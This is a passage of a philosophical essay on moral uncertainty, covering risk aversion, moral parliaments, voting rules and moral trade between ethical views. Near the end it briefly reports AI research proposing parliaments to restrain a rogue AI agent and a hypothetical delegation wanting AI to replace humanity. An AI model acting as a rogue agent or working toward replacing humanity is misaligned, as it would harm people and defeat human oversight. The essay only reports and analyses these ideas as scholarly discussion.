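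The two kinds of risk aversion give more similar results in the three-view case with a harm weight of 3. Both still give the satiable view its 1%. Each further unit for the linear view sets back the suffering-focused view by four units, one in lost resources and three in harm. On the logarithmic rule, the civilisation maximises 0.5 ln x_L + 0.2 ln(0.99 − 4x_L), which gives the linear view 17.7%. Buchak's rule with p² gives it 19.8%, the share at which the linear and suffering-focused views do equally well.

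| Rule | Linear / satiable / suffering-focused share | Linear value | Satiable value | Suffering-focused value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 0 / 1 / 99 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Logarithm | 17.7 / 1 / 81.3 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Buchak's rule with p² | 19.8 / 1 / 79.2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

A risk-averse civilisation can get a positive result on all three views by giving up about an eighth of the average or slightly less. Neither risk-averse division resembles 50/30/20, because the logarithmic derivation of proportionality assumes that each view is linear and unaffected by what the others receive. Risk aversion prevents disaster here, but the results on the linear and suffering-focused views are still poor, since neither comes near the 0.5 that would make the future mostly-great.

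### When the credences are uncertain

These calculations treat credences as exact numbers, which few people could honestly give for a moral view. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) gives several reasons to doubt one's moral confidence. For example, when people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain some date or quantity, the right answer falls outside the range far more than 10% of the time. Nobody can check moral judgements this way, but Tarsney suspects people are overconfident about those too.

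Greaves and colleagues describe a model of ambiguity aversion that replaces the single credence with a set of reasonable ones. For each option, the person finds the lowest and highest averages the set allows, then gives the lowest a weight of α and the highest a weight of 1 − α. A higher α means more pessimism.

Suppose the credence in the 60% view could reasonably be anything from 40% to 80%. Giving that view everything then yields an average between 0.4 and 0.8, while an even split yields 0.5 whatever the credence, which removes the ambiguity. The person will prefer the even split if the weight she gives the worst case, α, is above 0.75, because 0.4α + 0.8(1 − α) is then less than 0.5. Unknown probabilities alone therefore lead her to divide the resources only if she is very pessimistic, and she then divides them equally rather than in proportion to her best guess.

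### From hedging to risk aversion

Tarsney's dissertation defends hedging in the broad sense of taking stakes as well as probabilities into account. His main argument begins from an account of practical rationality, the "enkratic conception". It runs roughly as follows:

1. What it is rational for a person to do depends on her beliefs about how objectively valuable or choiceworthy her options are.
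2. A morally uncertain person divides her belief among views that disagree about this.
3. When a person is uncertain about facts, it is rational for her to consider both how likely each possibility is and how much is at stake, and moral uncertainty is relevantly similar.
4. Therefore, it is sometimes rationally required to hedge against moral uncertainty.

Weatherson and Harman would reject the inference from a person's moral beliefs to what she ought to do. Tarsney can answer that his claim concerns what is rational for her, which may differ from what the true moral principles require. But even if the argument succeeds, a risk-neutral person can accept every step of it and still give all her resources to one view. An argument for diversifying between linear views needs the further premise that it is reasonable to give up some expected moral value for a safer result.

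The threat of fanaticism might supply that premise. Baker considers a person with 99.999% credence in a moderate view and 0.001% in a fanatical one. Her first option is worth 10 on the moderate view and 5 on the fanatical view, while her second is worth 5 and 1,000,000. Weighted by her credences, the second option has the higher average, about 15 to 10, so a risk-neutral person must follow a view that she almost completely rejects. If she converts the values with a function that levels off at 100, the second option's average falls to about 5 and the first's is about 9.97, so she follows the moderate view.

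Baker finds this response plausible, but he points out that the ceiling removes real differences in stakes as well as absurd ones. Suppose a person has 49% credence in one moral view and 51% in a rival. One option is worth 100,000 on the first view and nothing on the second. Another is worth 10,000 on the second view and nothing on the first. After conversion, both large values are practically 100, so she must follow the second view, although ten times as much is at stake on the first, which she finds almost as likely.

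Buchak's rule doesn't solve the problem either. If the risk function gives tiny probabilities any weight, a view with high enough stakes can still dominate. If the function reduces tiny probabilities to zero, it may treat a small chance of doom as no chance. Baker also cites several other paradoxes for rules of this kind.

### Wanting to make a difference

A risk-averse person also has to decide what she is risk averse about. Greaves and colleagues distinguish aversion to risk in how good the world is from aversion to risk in how much difference one makes to it. In one of their examples, Mustafa can give $1,000 to either or both of two health charities. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run, but splitting the money could reduce his chance of achieving nothing to 25%. His aversion has to be about the difference he makes, because the world will contain a great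 deal of good and bad whatever he does.

Greaves and colleagues argue that aversion to risk in the difference one makes is not truly benevolent, because it can violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to produce something at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so. By benevolence they mean preferring one option to another exactly when it is better, and they think such preferences must respect stochastic dominance.

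They support the second step with a choice whose results depend on a fair coin. The following table shows how good the world would be in each case. The value for option B when the coin lands tails is one of many possible values.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 |

Option A makes a difference of 10 for certain, while B is equally likely to make a difference of 0 or 21. Someone who averages the square roots of these differences prefers A, by 3.16 to 2.29. But the resulting world is equally likely to be worth 10 or 20 under A, and 10 or 21 under B. B therefore stochastically dominates A, and a person who cared only about how good the world is would choose B.

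The example applies to moral uncertainty if we replace heads and tails with two moral views, each with 50% credence, and accept a common scale. A person who wants to do some good whichever view is correct will choose A. Without a common scale, however, we can't use stochastic dominance to choose between the options.

This objection applies to the logarithmic case for proportionality, which assigns zero value to a world where the civilisation achieves nothing. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth 1 on each of the two linear views. If the civilisation takes the logarithm of total value, it maximises 0.6 ln(1 + x) + 0.4 ln(2 − x), where x is the share of resources given to the 60% view, and that view gets 80% of the resources instead of 60%. If the rest of the universe is worth 2 or more on each view, the 60% view gets everything. If it is worth 1 on the 60% view and nothing on the 40%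 view, the 60% view gets only 20%.

The logarithm gives a split proportional to credence only if nothing else of value exists or the civilisation ignores whatever else does. A civilisation that ignores this other value is risk-averse about the difference it makes, which is the attitude that Greaves and colleagues criticise.

They also show that this attitude can defeat itself when several people have it. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both people choose them, exactly one will succeed. Each wants to be sure of saving someone, so each chooses the safe project. Together they save four lives and cause two small harms, but the two risky projects would have saved four lives for certain without the harm. Aversion to ambiguity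 about the difference one makes can cause the same kind of failure.

Two foundations that each want to hedge between moral views could make a similar mistake. If each divides its budget between both views, each has to pay for two sets of experts, whereas specialising in one view each would produce the same overall division of resources without the duplicated cost. They could avoid the mistake by caring about the difference they make together. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only those two, since including everyone leads back towards caring about the world as a whole.

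*Better difference-making views* explores ways of repairing the attitude. One is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them with those of doing nothing. In the coin example, doing nothing yields 0 and 10, A yields 10 and 20, and B yields 10 and 21. The sorted differences are 10 and 10 for A and 10 and 11 for B, so B correctly ranks above A. But under most of the repaired views, a person's preference between two options can depend on whether a third is available. And if the possibilities are moral views, sorting means comparing what an option achieves on one view with what inaction achieves on another, so it no longer ensures that one helps on each view.

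A civilisation that controls all the resources within its reach faces less of a coordination problem than Mustafa does. But it may share the universe with other civilisations, and it inherits what earlier generations have done. If it wants the world to be good, it should take both into account when deciding how to hedge.

### Risk aversion and human extinction

Pettigrew argues that a person who accepts a standard utilitarian account of value and is risk-averse about the value of the whole world may have to prefer human extinction to a risky future. The argument concerns uncertainty about facts within one moral view, but it shows how an emphasis on worst cases can lead to such a conclusion.

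He compares four futures, valuing each in years of extraordinarily happy human life. A long happy future is worth 10¹⁹ and has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Extinction within a century is worth 10⁴ and has a probability of 1 in 100. A long miserable future is worth −10¹⁹ and has a probability of 1 in 10 million. A mediocre future is worth 10¹¹ and has the remaining probability. A donor can either lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which makes the other three futures proportionally more likely, or raise it by the same amount. Lowering it increases the ordinary expected value by about a billion happy years.

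With a risk function of p¹·⁵, preventing extinction becomes the worst choice and hastening it the best. The weight of the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, because it is unlikely and better than every other outcome. The weight of the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million, which is almost five times the weight of the happy one, although the miserable future is a hundred times less likely. This degree of risk aversion isn't extreme, since it means preferring a guaranteed 35 new species to Sheila's 50% chance of 100.

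Pettigrew sets out the argument with four premises:

1. The morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory requires, given certain attitudes of one's own and certain attitudes that morality sets.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. In moral decisions, a person should use her own reasonable credences and attitude to risk, but morality determines how good each outcome is.
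4. In our present situation, a moderately risk-averse person who does this should favour hastening extinction over preventing it or doing nothing.

It follows that hastening extinction is morally correct for such a person. Pettigrew does not endorse this conclusion. He says many readers will take it to refute the utilitarian assumptions, and he remains agnostic about what to infer.

The fourth premise is fairly but not completely robust in his model. If art, knowledge and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, without making the miserable one any worse, preventing extinction would be the better option at p¹·⁵. At p¹·⁶, even an eightfold increase would not be enough.

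Pettigrew also offers a stronger argument, meant to apply to people who are not risk averse themselves. In his example, the leader of eight roped hikers must decide whether to continue up a dangerous mountain, and she knows that three of the others would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should descend, and concludes that people who make risky decisions for others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. Future generations will probably include many risk-averse people, so everyone might have to act on their behalf as if risk averse.

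Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the hikers' case better. It would also explain why someone may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash without knowing the friend's attitude to risk. They add that our choices influence who will exist and how those people will feel about risk. Suppose a woman can either have a child now, who would be cautious and have uncertain prospects, or wait and have a different child, who would be daring and have a safe but unexciting life. Each child's attitude to risk favours the choice that would have produced the other child, so if the mother must follow the attitude of the child she actually has, she chooses wrongly whatever she does.

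*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* also argues that no known way of combining different people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk and works when our choices determine who exists. Together, these problems are strong objections to acting on the presumed caution of future people, but they don't affect the argument from a person's own risk aversion.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply to that argument that someone who fears a miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, making good or middling futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully, since not everyone would volunteer, and violent means might make misery more likely. This is a convincing reply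 to the practical recommendation, but it doesn't refute the underlying judgement that an empty future could be better than a promising but risky one.

The same judgement follows across moral views in the three-view case. Under Buchak's rule with p², the 50/30/20 split scores −0.10, so the civilisation would rather leave everything unused. But as in Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's reply, it has a better alternative. The 19.8/1/79.2 split scores 0.27, because it reduces the harm directly without giving up everything of value on those views.

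### Whether morality settles the attitude to risk

Perhaps the correct moral view itself determines how much risk to accept, since some moral views include an attitude to risk. Baker describes a form of utilitarianism on which an option's choiceworthiness is its expected total wellbeing, so its followers must be risk neutral about factual uncertainty. A different form could give less weight to unlikely gains. A morally uncertain person could treat these as separate views and divide her credence between them. Pettigrew, by contrast, holds that an account of what is good specifies only the ends of action, and that decision theory governs the choice of means under uncertainty.

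Neither position settles how a person should choose between moral views. In the 60/40 example, each linear view might require risk neutrality about facts, and someone certain of that view would gamble accordingly. But neither view covers what to do with 60% credence in one and 40% in the other. An attitude to moral risk therefore has to come from outside the views being compared.

Baker argues that anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be uncertain whether risk aversion about moral value is appropriate, and how much. If they try to settle this by averaging again, the fanatical view prevails again. Ignoring the risk-neutral rule is an enormous loss by that rule's own standard, while following it is only a small loss by the standard of the risk-averse rule. The risk-neutral rule will therefore dominate the average even if they think it is probably mistaken.

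Baker mentions but does not develop one way to stop the regress, which is to say that people should follow the true decision theory even if they are uncertain which one it is. An advocate of hedging would then have to explain why uncertainty about morality affects what a person ought to do but uncertainty about decision theory does not.

Without resolving any of this, a civilisation could still conclude that risk aversion never gives the more credible of two views less than half of the resources, provided the views are linear, mutually indifferent and on a common scale, and there is nothing else of value to consider. Whether that view should get half, 60% or everything depends on the civilisation's attitude to risk, which it has to choose for itself.

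## Moral parliaments and their voting rules

A civilisation with no principled way to choose its attitude to moral risk could instead use a procedure such as a moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates represent rival moral views. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. He described it in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*. He doubted that one can simply average across moral views, since many of them deny that one should always maximise an average. His example was a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her utilitarian delegates would give up influence on most issues to get their way on the few they care about most, so she might donate some of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets out the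 idea in full.

Each view gets seats in proportion to the person's credence in it, so a view with 20% credence has 20 delegates out of 100. The parliament considers a motion, which is a list of options. Before the vote, delegates may propose further options, agree on a compromise, or trade votes on one motion for votes on another. Each delegate then votes for one option. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

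Like Lloyd's property rights theory, the procedure needs no common scale of value across moral views and avoids fanaticism, because a view's power depends only on the credence assigned to it.

### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Three of her moral views are utilitarian and permit only the meal with the best overall consequences. One counts only the welfare of humans, another also counts that of vertebrates such as pigs, and the third counts that of all animals, including clams. The fourth view forbids eating pork.

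| Option | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Credence that it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible | 30% |

Kira orders the pie if she follows her favourite theory, and the linguine if she follows her favourite option, meaning the one most likely to be permissible. Under proportional chances voting without negotiation, the pie has a 40% chance of being chosen. The linguine's chance is between 30% and 50% and the curry's is between 10% and 30%, depending on how the No Pork delegates vote.

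Three delegations strongly oppose the pie, one strongly opposes the linguine and none strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think negotiation would probably lead to the curry, but they admit that the example doesn't contain enough detail for a formal verdict.

The curry is a sensible choice, but the delegates would probably struggle to agree on it if dinner were their only decision. The curry is the worst of the three meals on the Human Welfare view, so its 40 delegates would prefer any lottery to a guaranteed curry, and nobody could offer them anything in return for accepting it. If the parliament were also deciding about Kira's health or career, they could trade their votes on dinner for small concessions on those issues, because a slightly less enjoyable meal matters little to them.

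### Why proportional chances encourage compromise

When the option with the most votes wins, delegates who share a moral view and make up 51% of the parliament get everything they want and have no reason to negotiate. Under proportional chances voting, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority can gain by winning over a small minority.

Suppose one view has 60 delegates and another has 40. Option A is worth 1 on the first view and 0 on the second, and option B is the reverse. If each delegation votes for its favourite and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, the outcome is worth 0.6 on average to the first delegation and 0.4 to the second. Each delegation will accept a compromise only if it is worth more to it than that average. Both would therefore prefer an option C worth 0.9 on each view, but the larger delegation would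 reject C if it were worth only 0.5 on each.

Newberry and Ord argue that this is closer to our intuitions about compromise than maximising expected choiceworthiness is. Suppose the two views have equal credence and C is worth 0.6 on each. Averaging then recommends C. If we double all the second view's values, B averages 1 and C averages 0.9, so averaging recommends B instead. Doubling the values makes no difference to the parliament, because the second view's delegates still prefer C to a 50% chance of B.

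Newberry and Ord also suggest that some versions of the parliament could choose a compromise that averaging would reject at any exchange rate, such as an option worth 0.45 on each view. Under proportional chances voting, delegates who care about average results would reject this option because the lottery gives each of them 0.5 on average. They would have to be averse to risk to accept it, and the civilisation would again have to decide how averse they should be.

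### Leaving a grave decision to chance

One objection to the lottery is that it can select an option that almost nobody supports. A view with 5% credence could have a 5% chance of permanently deciding whether digital minds have legal rights. Newberry and Ord accept that the rule's virtues may seem less compelling once such an option has won.

Negotiation can't prevent this when there are only two options and the delegates disagree about which is better. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% that it is seriously wrong. She models the parliament as a formal bargaining problem and finds that it recommends eating meat with 90% probability, however serious the wrong would be.

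In Bostrom's version, the delegates negotiate and vote believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote, but the option with the most votes always wins. This keeps the incentive to compromise and removes the randomness. Newberry and Ord note that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, whereas we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. A civilisation with actual representatives for each view could not use this method for long.

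The trick also has a less obvious drawback. Delegates who believe in the lottery have a reason to compromise but no reason to unite against an option they all oppose. Suppose the No Pork delegates vote for the curry, so that the pie has 40 votes and the linguine and curry have 30 each. If the other three delegations knew that the option with the most votes would win, they could stop the pie by combining their 60 votes. But they believe in the lottery, where moving votes between linguine and curry would leave the pie's chance at 40%, so they see no reason to combine them. The pie then wins, although Kira has 60% credence that eating it is wrong.

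### The three-view case in parliament

In the three-view case, the linear, satiable and suffering-focused views have 50, 30 and 20 delegates. Suppose the delegates vote only on which view should control all the resources, and make no deals. Under proportional chances voting, the linear view has a 50% chance of controlling everything, an outcome worth −3 on the suffering-focused view. The average result on the suffering-focused view is 0.5 × (−3) + 0.2 × 1 = −1.3. The averages on the linear and satiable views are 0.5 and 0.3.

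If the parliament divides the resources into 100 equal parcels and votes on each separately, the suffering-focused view wins 20 parcels on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. The satiable view needs only one parcel and is practically certain to get it. With only ten larger parcels, it would still have a 97% chance of winning at least one.

| Procedure | Linear value | Satiable value | Suffering-focused value |
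|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, proportional chances (average) | 0.50 | 0.30 | −1.30 |
| 100 votes, proportional chances (average) | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.30 |
| Fixed 50/30/20 split | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.30 |
| One vote or 100, most votes wins | 1.00 | 0 | −3.00 |
| Agreed 51/1/48 division | 0.51 | 1.00 | −1.05 |

On the suffering-focused view, holding many votes makes the result less dependent on luck but doesn't reduce the harm. The standard deviation falls from 1.73 with one vote to 0.17 with 100, so an outcome worse than nothing goes from likely to almost certain.

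Apart from its effect on the satiable view, the fixed split is no better on average than the single lottery. In Greaves's bargaining model, splitting a budget and drawing lots for it likewise rank equally when the views are linear. People who want to hedge do not usually want a lottery, so Greaves doubts that being able to justify splitting counts in the model's favour.

Under Bostrom's variant, dividing the resources into parcels is not enough to hedge. The linear view has more votes than either rival on every parcel, so without deals it wins all 100. A parliament therefore hedges only if it holds many lotteries over divisible resources or gives the delegates something to agree on.

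If delegates may propose any division of the stock, they can improve on the lottery. For example, a division of 51/1/48 is better on all three views than the average result of one vote. But it is still worth −1.05 on the suffering-focused view, so doing better than the lottery is a weak guarantee when the lottery is this bad.

### Who sets the agenda

A parliament's result depends heavily on which motions come before it. In a comment quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom acknowledges that he and Ord had not defined a rule for setting the agenda. They also wanted to rule out blackmail but had not fully specified what counts as blackmail. For example, a delegation might propose something horrible that it doesn't want because another delegation would make concessions to stop it.

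One reader in the same discussion describes a parliament with only one decision to make. On the first view, option A is vastly worse than option B. On the second, which is slightly more probable, A is a tiny bit better. If the option with the most votes wins, the parliament chooses A. Other readers suggest that the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, or that the agenda include bills that will never take effect. Either method would give delegates of the first view something to trade, but the result would depend on imaginary decisions that somebody has to choose.

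Real decisions can serve the same purpose if the parliament considers them together. In Greaves's example, credence is split equally between utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. One decision is whether to kill one person or let two die, and the other is whether to donate to reducing existential risk or to needy people nearby. The first number in each pair is the utilitarian value and the second is the common-sense value.

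| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reduce existential risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support the local needy | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If each delegation votes for its favourite combination, the lottery is worth 0 on average to both. If the utilitarians give way on killing and the other delegation gives way on the donation, each gets 9. Like the trades between Lloyd's owners, the deal reflects what is at stake on each view without requiring a common scale.

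This suggests putting as many decisions as possible into one motion. Newberry and Ord consider a parliament that meets only once, to settle everything a person will ever do. Such a parliament would give the delegates the most room for compromise, but nobody could work out what they would agree to. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament, which is practical but gives a good deal of power to whoever decides.

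Handling decisions separately can also produce cycles. Suppose three views have equal credence. The first ranks the options A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. In a series of two-way votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. If the parliament first votes between two options and then pits the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result.

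Proportional chances voting weakens this power but doesn't remove it. Each two-way vote gives the more popular option a 2/3 chance, so the option held back wins with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. In a single vote on all three options, its chance would be 1/3.

Newberry and Ord regard cycles as a major theoretical defect. A person who follows them can make a series of choices that every view ranks below some other available series. They also think some such defect is almost inevitable for any rule that avoids fanaticism. They cite a result by Nick Beckstead showing that a rule must allow cycles if it is neither reckless about tiny chances of huge gains nor excessively timid.

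### Counting views and voting strategically

A parliament handles the problem of how to count theories better than My Favorite Theory does. Newberry and Ord describe a person with 90% credence in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Egoism is her favourite theory because each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%. In a parliament of 100 delegates, the 90 utilitarians vote as individuals, so if they all favour the same option, it makes no difference whether they belong to one party or ten.

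Splitting a view into variants does make a difference if the variants favour different options. Suppose the linear view in the three-view case consists of five variants with 10% credence each that disagree about how best to use resources. Under proportional chances voting, the variants together still have a 50% chance of winning. Under Bostrom's version of the rule, the satiable view's 30 votes beat each variant's 10 unless the variants agree on a common option. They might gain little by agreeing, because on a linear view, resources used in the wrong way may be worth almost nothing.

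Delegates might also vote insincerely, since in most elections a voter sometimes does better by abandoning a favourite who can't win. Newberry and Ord suggest stipulating that imaginary delegates don't do this. Under proportional chances voting without deals, a delegate does best by voting for her true favourite, because her vote matters only if the lottery selects it, and then it decides the outcome.

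*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the same property in a model of how one AI system could serve many people. It examines random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and does what she wants. Picking a new person for each query has the same overall effect as taking a weighted average of what everyone wants, much as 100 lotteries over parcels approach a proportional split. But the paper also proves that the worst-case loss of total welfare has no limit.

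*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) reaches a milder result with a model in which people usually, but not always, pick the option they value most. The loss is limited, but it can still grow in proportion to the number of options. Random dictatorship can waste a lot of value when, for example, ten equally credible views each have a project worth 1 on that view and nothing on the others, while an eleventh project is worth 0.99 on all ten. If everyone votes sincerely and nobody makes a deal, the eleventh project gets no votes, and the average result on each view is 0.1.

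Deals solve this problem but make honesty an issue again. In the earlier example with 60 and 40 delegates, both delegations do better if they all vote for C, which is worth 0.9 on each view. But if the 40 keep their promise and the 60 secretly vote for A, the larger delegation gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. The smaller one could also gain by cheating, and if both cheat they are back to 0.6 and 0.4. Proportional chances voting therefore produces compromise only if delegates can bind themselves to their agreements. We can easily stipulate this in a thought experiment, but real institutions would have to enforce the agreements.

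### Parliaments in software

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, which Derek Shiller announced in July 2024, lets donors run a simplified parliament. Users assign delegates to worldviews and choose a method for combining their judgements. Each worldview sets weights for different kinds of beings, present and future people, preventing harm versus creating benefits, sources of value such as pleasure or justice, and risk. The tool scores 19 hypothetical charitable projects on the same features and calculates how strongly each worldview supports each project.

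Rethink Priorities used the tool to model the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. In a 2019 survey, about two-thirds of respondents identified as utilitarian. The parliament divided money among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Global catastrophic risks |
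| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Projects in several areas, with little for standard global health work |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest range of projects |

The same delegates therefore recommended very different portfolios under different voting rules. This is good evidence that the choice of rule matters, but it doesn't show that the more diversified portfolios are better. The moral marketplace, for example, gives each worldview its own share of the budget, which nearly guarantees diversification.

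Assumptions about facts can matter just as much. Rethink Priorities gave every worldview the same number of delegates, then multiplied by ten the assumed effects of a project that raises public awareness of existential threats. The project became a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. Rethink Priorities also found it hard to agree on numbers for the worldviews, and warns that views based on duties may not fit a system that scores everything by value. In its later version for animal charities, which it calls a proof of concept, ranked-choice voting again selected shrimp.

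Some AI researchers have proposed moral parliaments to guide AI systems. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests that a parliament could restrain a rogue AI agent faster than a human could. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a hypothetical parliament in which a utilitarian delegation wants AI to replace humanity and a Kantian delegation adamantly opposes this. The paper acknowledges that the procedure doesn't guarantee a good outcome for humans.

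*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) describes a moral parliament with AI delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate drafts an answer to a moral question, the others revise it in turn, and all of them score the results. The answer with the highest credence-weighted score wins, so the final step is closer to expected choiceworthiness than to proportional chances voting.

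The experiment tested only the scoring, not whether the delegates would reach good compromises. Three language models received 40 examples that people had scored under each theory, then scored 20 new answers. Their errors were 35%, 72% and 64% smaller than when the same models gave one score for all three theories. The comparison favours the parliament, because the single-score versions received no examples and couldn't have matched the human scores anyway. In one example, lying to prevent harm scores 0 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue ethics, and no single number is close to all three. The experiment does show that language models can imitate the scores of different moral theories.

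A 2026 project, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, used six delegates to write constitutions for a future superintelligent AI. Five represented ethical traditions such as Kantianism and virtue ethics. The sixth represented norms that advanced civilisations elsewhere in the universe might share, and its voting weight ranged from 0% to 90%. The project then tested the constitutions on several leading AI models in 30 moral dilemmas. According to the write-up, *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, the delegates amended a 37-clause draft one clause at a time. This narrow agenda leaves less room for trades between clauses than a single vote on the whole document would. The write-up also includes the caveat that people and language models may both be unable to say much that is rigorous about the character of such an AI.

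*Habermolt* (2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of human users. The agents have no perspectives of their own and represent people rather than moral theories, so a view that no user holds has no delegate.

Experiments with AI panels suggest that the choice of delegates and the rules of debate both affect the outcome. Zohny (2025) ran bioethics debates between AI personas and found that changing the moral perspectives represented could materially change the result, even with the same facts. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that the debate format also affects moral judgments. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* reports that, in dilemmas about directly harming one person to benefit others, every model tested rated the harm as more acceptable when deliberating in a group than when judging alone. AI delegates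 could therefore drift towards one moral view during a debate even if nobody's credence in that view had changed.

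## Bargaining and trade between moral views

Under fixed shares, each moral view's resources go to the use that view ranks highest, even when a slightly different use would be almost as good on that view and far better on another. Trade between the views can secure such changes, and it offers the best hope of getting more than a mediocre result from a split.

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the term moral trade for trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, while her friend Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he gives up meat. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he accepts because his small sacrifice will send several hundred dollars a year to poor people. Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves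 for animals at a modest cost. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

Even people with opposite aims can trade if they agree about something else. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one for gun control. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could still redirect $1,000 each, leaving him $9,000 for his campaign. The deal can also work when they disagree about facts. If each thinks a dollar does twice as much for their own campaign as for the other, each values the two opposing donations at a net $500 for their own side. Each then prefers the deal if a dollar for Oxfam is worth more than a quarter of a dollar for their campaign.

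A trade has to leave both parties better off than they would be without it. Sometimes no simple deal does this. Suppose two people each value an afternoon on their own project at 5. If they work together, the result is worth 9 to the person whose project they choose and 4 to the other, who would therefore refuse. Ord suggests choosing the project by coin toss, which in this example is worth 6.5 on average to each person. Alternatively, the person who gets help could redirect some of her charitable donations to a cause the other prefers.

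### A trade in the three-view case

The 50/30/20 split leaves room for a similar deal, because the linear view's projects cause all the harm under the suffering-focused view. Suppose these projects have a harmless version, perhaps one that creates only lives with almost no risk of serious suffering, and that this version is worth a tenth less under the linear view.

Imagine that each view has a representative, like the owners in Lloyd's theory. The linear representative won't choose the harmless version without getting something in return, because her result would fall to 0.45. But the suffering-focused representative can give up 10 of her 20 percentage points to the linear representative, who in return uses all 60 of hers harmlessly.

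| Arrangement | Linear value | Satiable value | Suffering-focused value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 split, no trade | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 − 3 × 0.50 = −1.30 |
| Harmless version, no payment | 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Harmless version, payment of 10 points | 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 | 1 | 0.10 |

The trade changes the result on the suffering-focused view from disastrous to slightly better than nothing, and it also improves the result on the linear view. The risk-averse divisions worked out earlier also gave a positive result on every view, but only by cutting the linear view to 0.2 or less.

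The two representatives could agree to convert every project only if the harmless version sacrificed no more than about 29% of the value. Above that, even all 20 of the suffering-focused representative's points would not be enough compensation, though the two could still agree to convert some projects.

The satiable representative also has 29 points that she doesn't need. If the civilisation divided those between the linear and suffering-focused views, it could reach 0.47 on both of them and 1 on the satiable view. This is close to mostly-great on all three, and far better than the original split. The two lower scores still fall short of 0.5 because those views compete for every point.

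### The Nash solution and the disagreement point

The payment of 10 points was an arbitrary choice. The linear representative would accept anything above 5.6 points, and the suffering-focused representative would rather give up all 20 than return to −1.3. Economists most often choose between such deals using a rule that John Nash published in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Let dᵢ be the value on view i at the disagreement point and uᵢ the value under a proposed deal. Among the deals that leave nobody worse off than at the disagreement point, the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises

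(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

where the exponents p₁ to pₙ are the credences. The symmetric version leaves out the exponents, so every party counts equally. It favours an even division of the gains. A deal that gives two parties gains of 4 each scores 4 × 4 = 16, while one that gives them 2 and 6 scores only 12.

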